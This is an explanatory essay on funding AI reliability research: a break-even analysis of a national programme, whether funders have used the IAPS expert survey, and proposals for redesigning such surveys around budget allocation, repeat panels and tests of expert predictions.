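RAND's break-even analysis of March 2026 concerns the size of the whole budget, not how to divide it. It examines whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page where the public can vote on related claims. In a break-even analysis, researchers calculate how much good a programme would have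 to do to cover its cost, then consider whether that is believable.

Using the figures in the IAPS survey, we can calculate that a $10 million grant breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. An accident that kills 100 people amounts to a $1.3 billion loss if each life is valued at $13 million, close to the value US regulators have used, so the grant would have to lower its probability by about 0.8 percentage points. A national programme that costs $10 billion could break even by preventing a single $10 billion loss only if that loss were certain without the programme and impossible with it. Otherwise, it would have to lower the probability of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point, prevent many smaller losses, or bring other benefits, such as wider use of AI in hospitals.

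Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can estimate a programme's benefits well but people can agree that they exceed some minimum. It can also clarify a dispute about whether a programme is worth its cost, by showing that one person expects it to reduce risk by two points and another by 0.01. But a programme that breaks even can still be a poor choice if the same money would do more elsewhere, and the analysis doesn't identify which projects within the programme would produce the benefit. A government could reasonably use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion, and then use surveys, calls for proposals and its own staff to decide how to spend it.

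### Whether funders have used the surveys

No funder seems to have said publicly that it used the IAPS survey to choose a grant or set a budget. The most obvious candidate in 2025 was Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals, but it closed in April, before the survey came out in May. Several of the call's 21 topics, such as whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, overlap with areas that respondents rated highly. This overlap shows only that grantmakers and respondents had similar views.

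The clearest attempt to use the survey's results is a memo to the US government by Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the survey. He cites "substantial expert consensus" for three groups of priorities: the science of how AI abilities emerge, the security of hardware and infrastructure, and research on AI agents. These resemble the survey's findings, although "consensus" is a strong word for security, where some areas were among the most disputed.

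The budget in Kraprayoon's memo doesn't come from the survey. He proposes a fellowship that would cost around $40 million a year, including money for quick grants, and could start as a pilot of $5 million to $10 million. He also suggests that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to reliability and security. The survey offers some support for adding money to these areas, but none for taking it from other AI research, because respondents didn't rate what the agencies would have to cut.

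The lack of public acknowledgement is only weak evidence that surveys have no influence. Funders seldom explain in detail why they chose a topic, and a grantmaker might notice an unfamiliar area in a ranking and find a good project there months later. Still, a survey is more likely to affect a budget when the funder helps design it. The World Health Organization has coordinated several CHNRI exercises, so it could ask about decisions it was facing. IAPS chose $10 million over two years as a practical amount for funders in general, but a foundation that gives grants of $500,000 might have needed a different question.

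### A survey designed for budgets

The most useful change would be to have respondents divide a budget. They could see what each area receives now and then allocate the next $100 million in blocks of $5 million. A block given to one area can't go to another, so respondents couldn't call everything a priority. Seeing current funding would also make them consider what more money would add in each area.

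Nobody can sensibly divide a budget among 105 areas. Respondents could instead divide money among a few areas in their own category, while a smaller group with broader knowledge divides it among the categories. Survey designers would have to watch for people who spread money evenly to avoid a difficult choice. They could check for this by showing some respondents a list in which one area has been split into two. If the two halves together attract far more money than the original area did, the answers depend too much on how the form divides the areas.

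The same approach could identify bottlenecks within an area. Suppose respondents have $10 million for research on AI control and can spend it on salaries for people available now, training for future supervisors, computing power, or access to models, or return some of it. Someone who thinks the field has no shortage of money can return most of it, which an agreement scale doesn't allow. Someone who spends $7 million on training supervisors is reporting a talent constraint that money could relieve. Researchers could also ask how respondents' answers would change with a budget of $100 million.

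Repeating the survey with the same panel each year would make changes easier to interpret. If different experts rate an area 4.2 one year and 3.8 the next, the area may have received enough money, or the second group may have been stricter. Keeping the same people mostly rules out the second explanation. Some members will drop out, so organisers need to add new ones and report the results for continuing members separately. Kraprayoon proposes that US science agencies publish an annual survey of progress and priorities, which could use such a panel.

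A panel would also let organisers check predictions. They could ask experts how likely a particular project is to meet a stated goal within two years, then compare the answers with what happened. After a few rounds, organisers could see whether the experts can predict which grants will succeed, and perhaps give more weight to those who can.

Survey organisers should record each respondent's specialism and main source of funding, as O'Brien and colleagues partly suggest, and have everyone rate one randomly chosen neighbouring category as well as their own. If interpretability researchers gave their own field 4.4 for tractability and people in neighbouring fields gave it 3.7, readers would know how much the rating depends on who answers, but not whether the specialists are biased or better informed. A funder could still be more confident about areas that both groups rate highly.

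Publishing the individual ratings would let others test the conclusions, for example by leaving out each person's ratings of their own field, or by checking whether the same people rated an area highly for both importance and tractability. Protecting anonymity makes this difficult in a small survey. Only one IAPS respondent worked mainly for a government, and colleagues might easily identify that person from a few more details. Organisers could publish broad groups instead of exact specialisms, ask respondents for permission, and give researchers access to the full data under an agreement.

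None of this would be expensive. Paying 100 experts $500 each would cost $50,000, or 0.5% of the $10 million in the IAPS question. A foundation could then test whether the ratings help. If it had money for ten pilot projects, it could fund one in each of the five highest-rated areas and one in each of five areas chosen at random from the rest of the list. Two years later, reviewers who don't know how the foundation chose the projects could assess what each had achieved. Ten projects would be too few to show much, but several rounds would produce evidence about whether projects in highly rated areas achieve more, which a survey of opinions can't provide.
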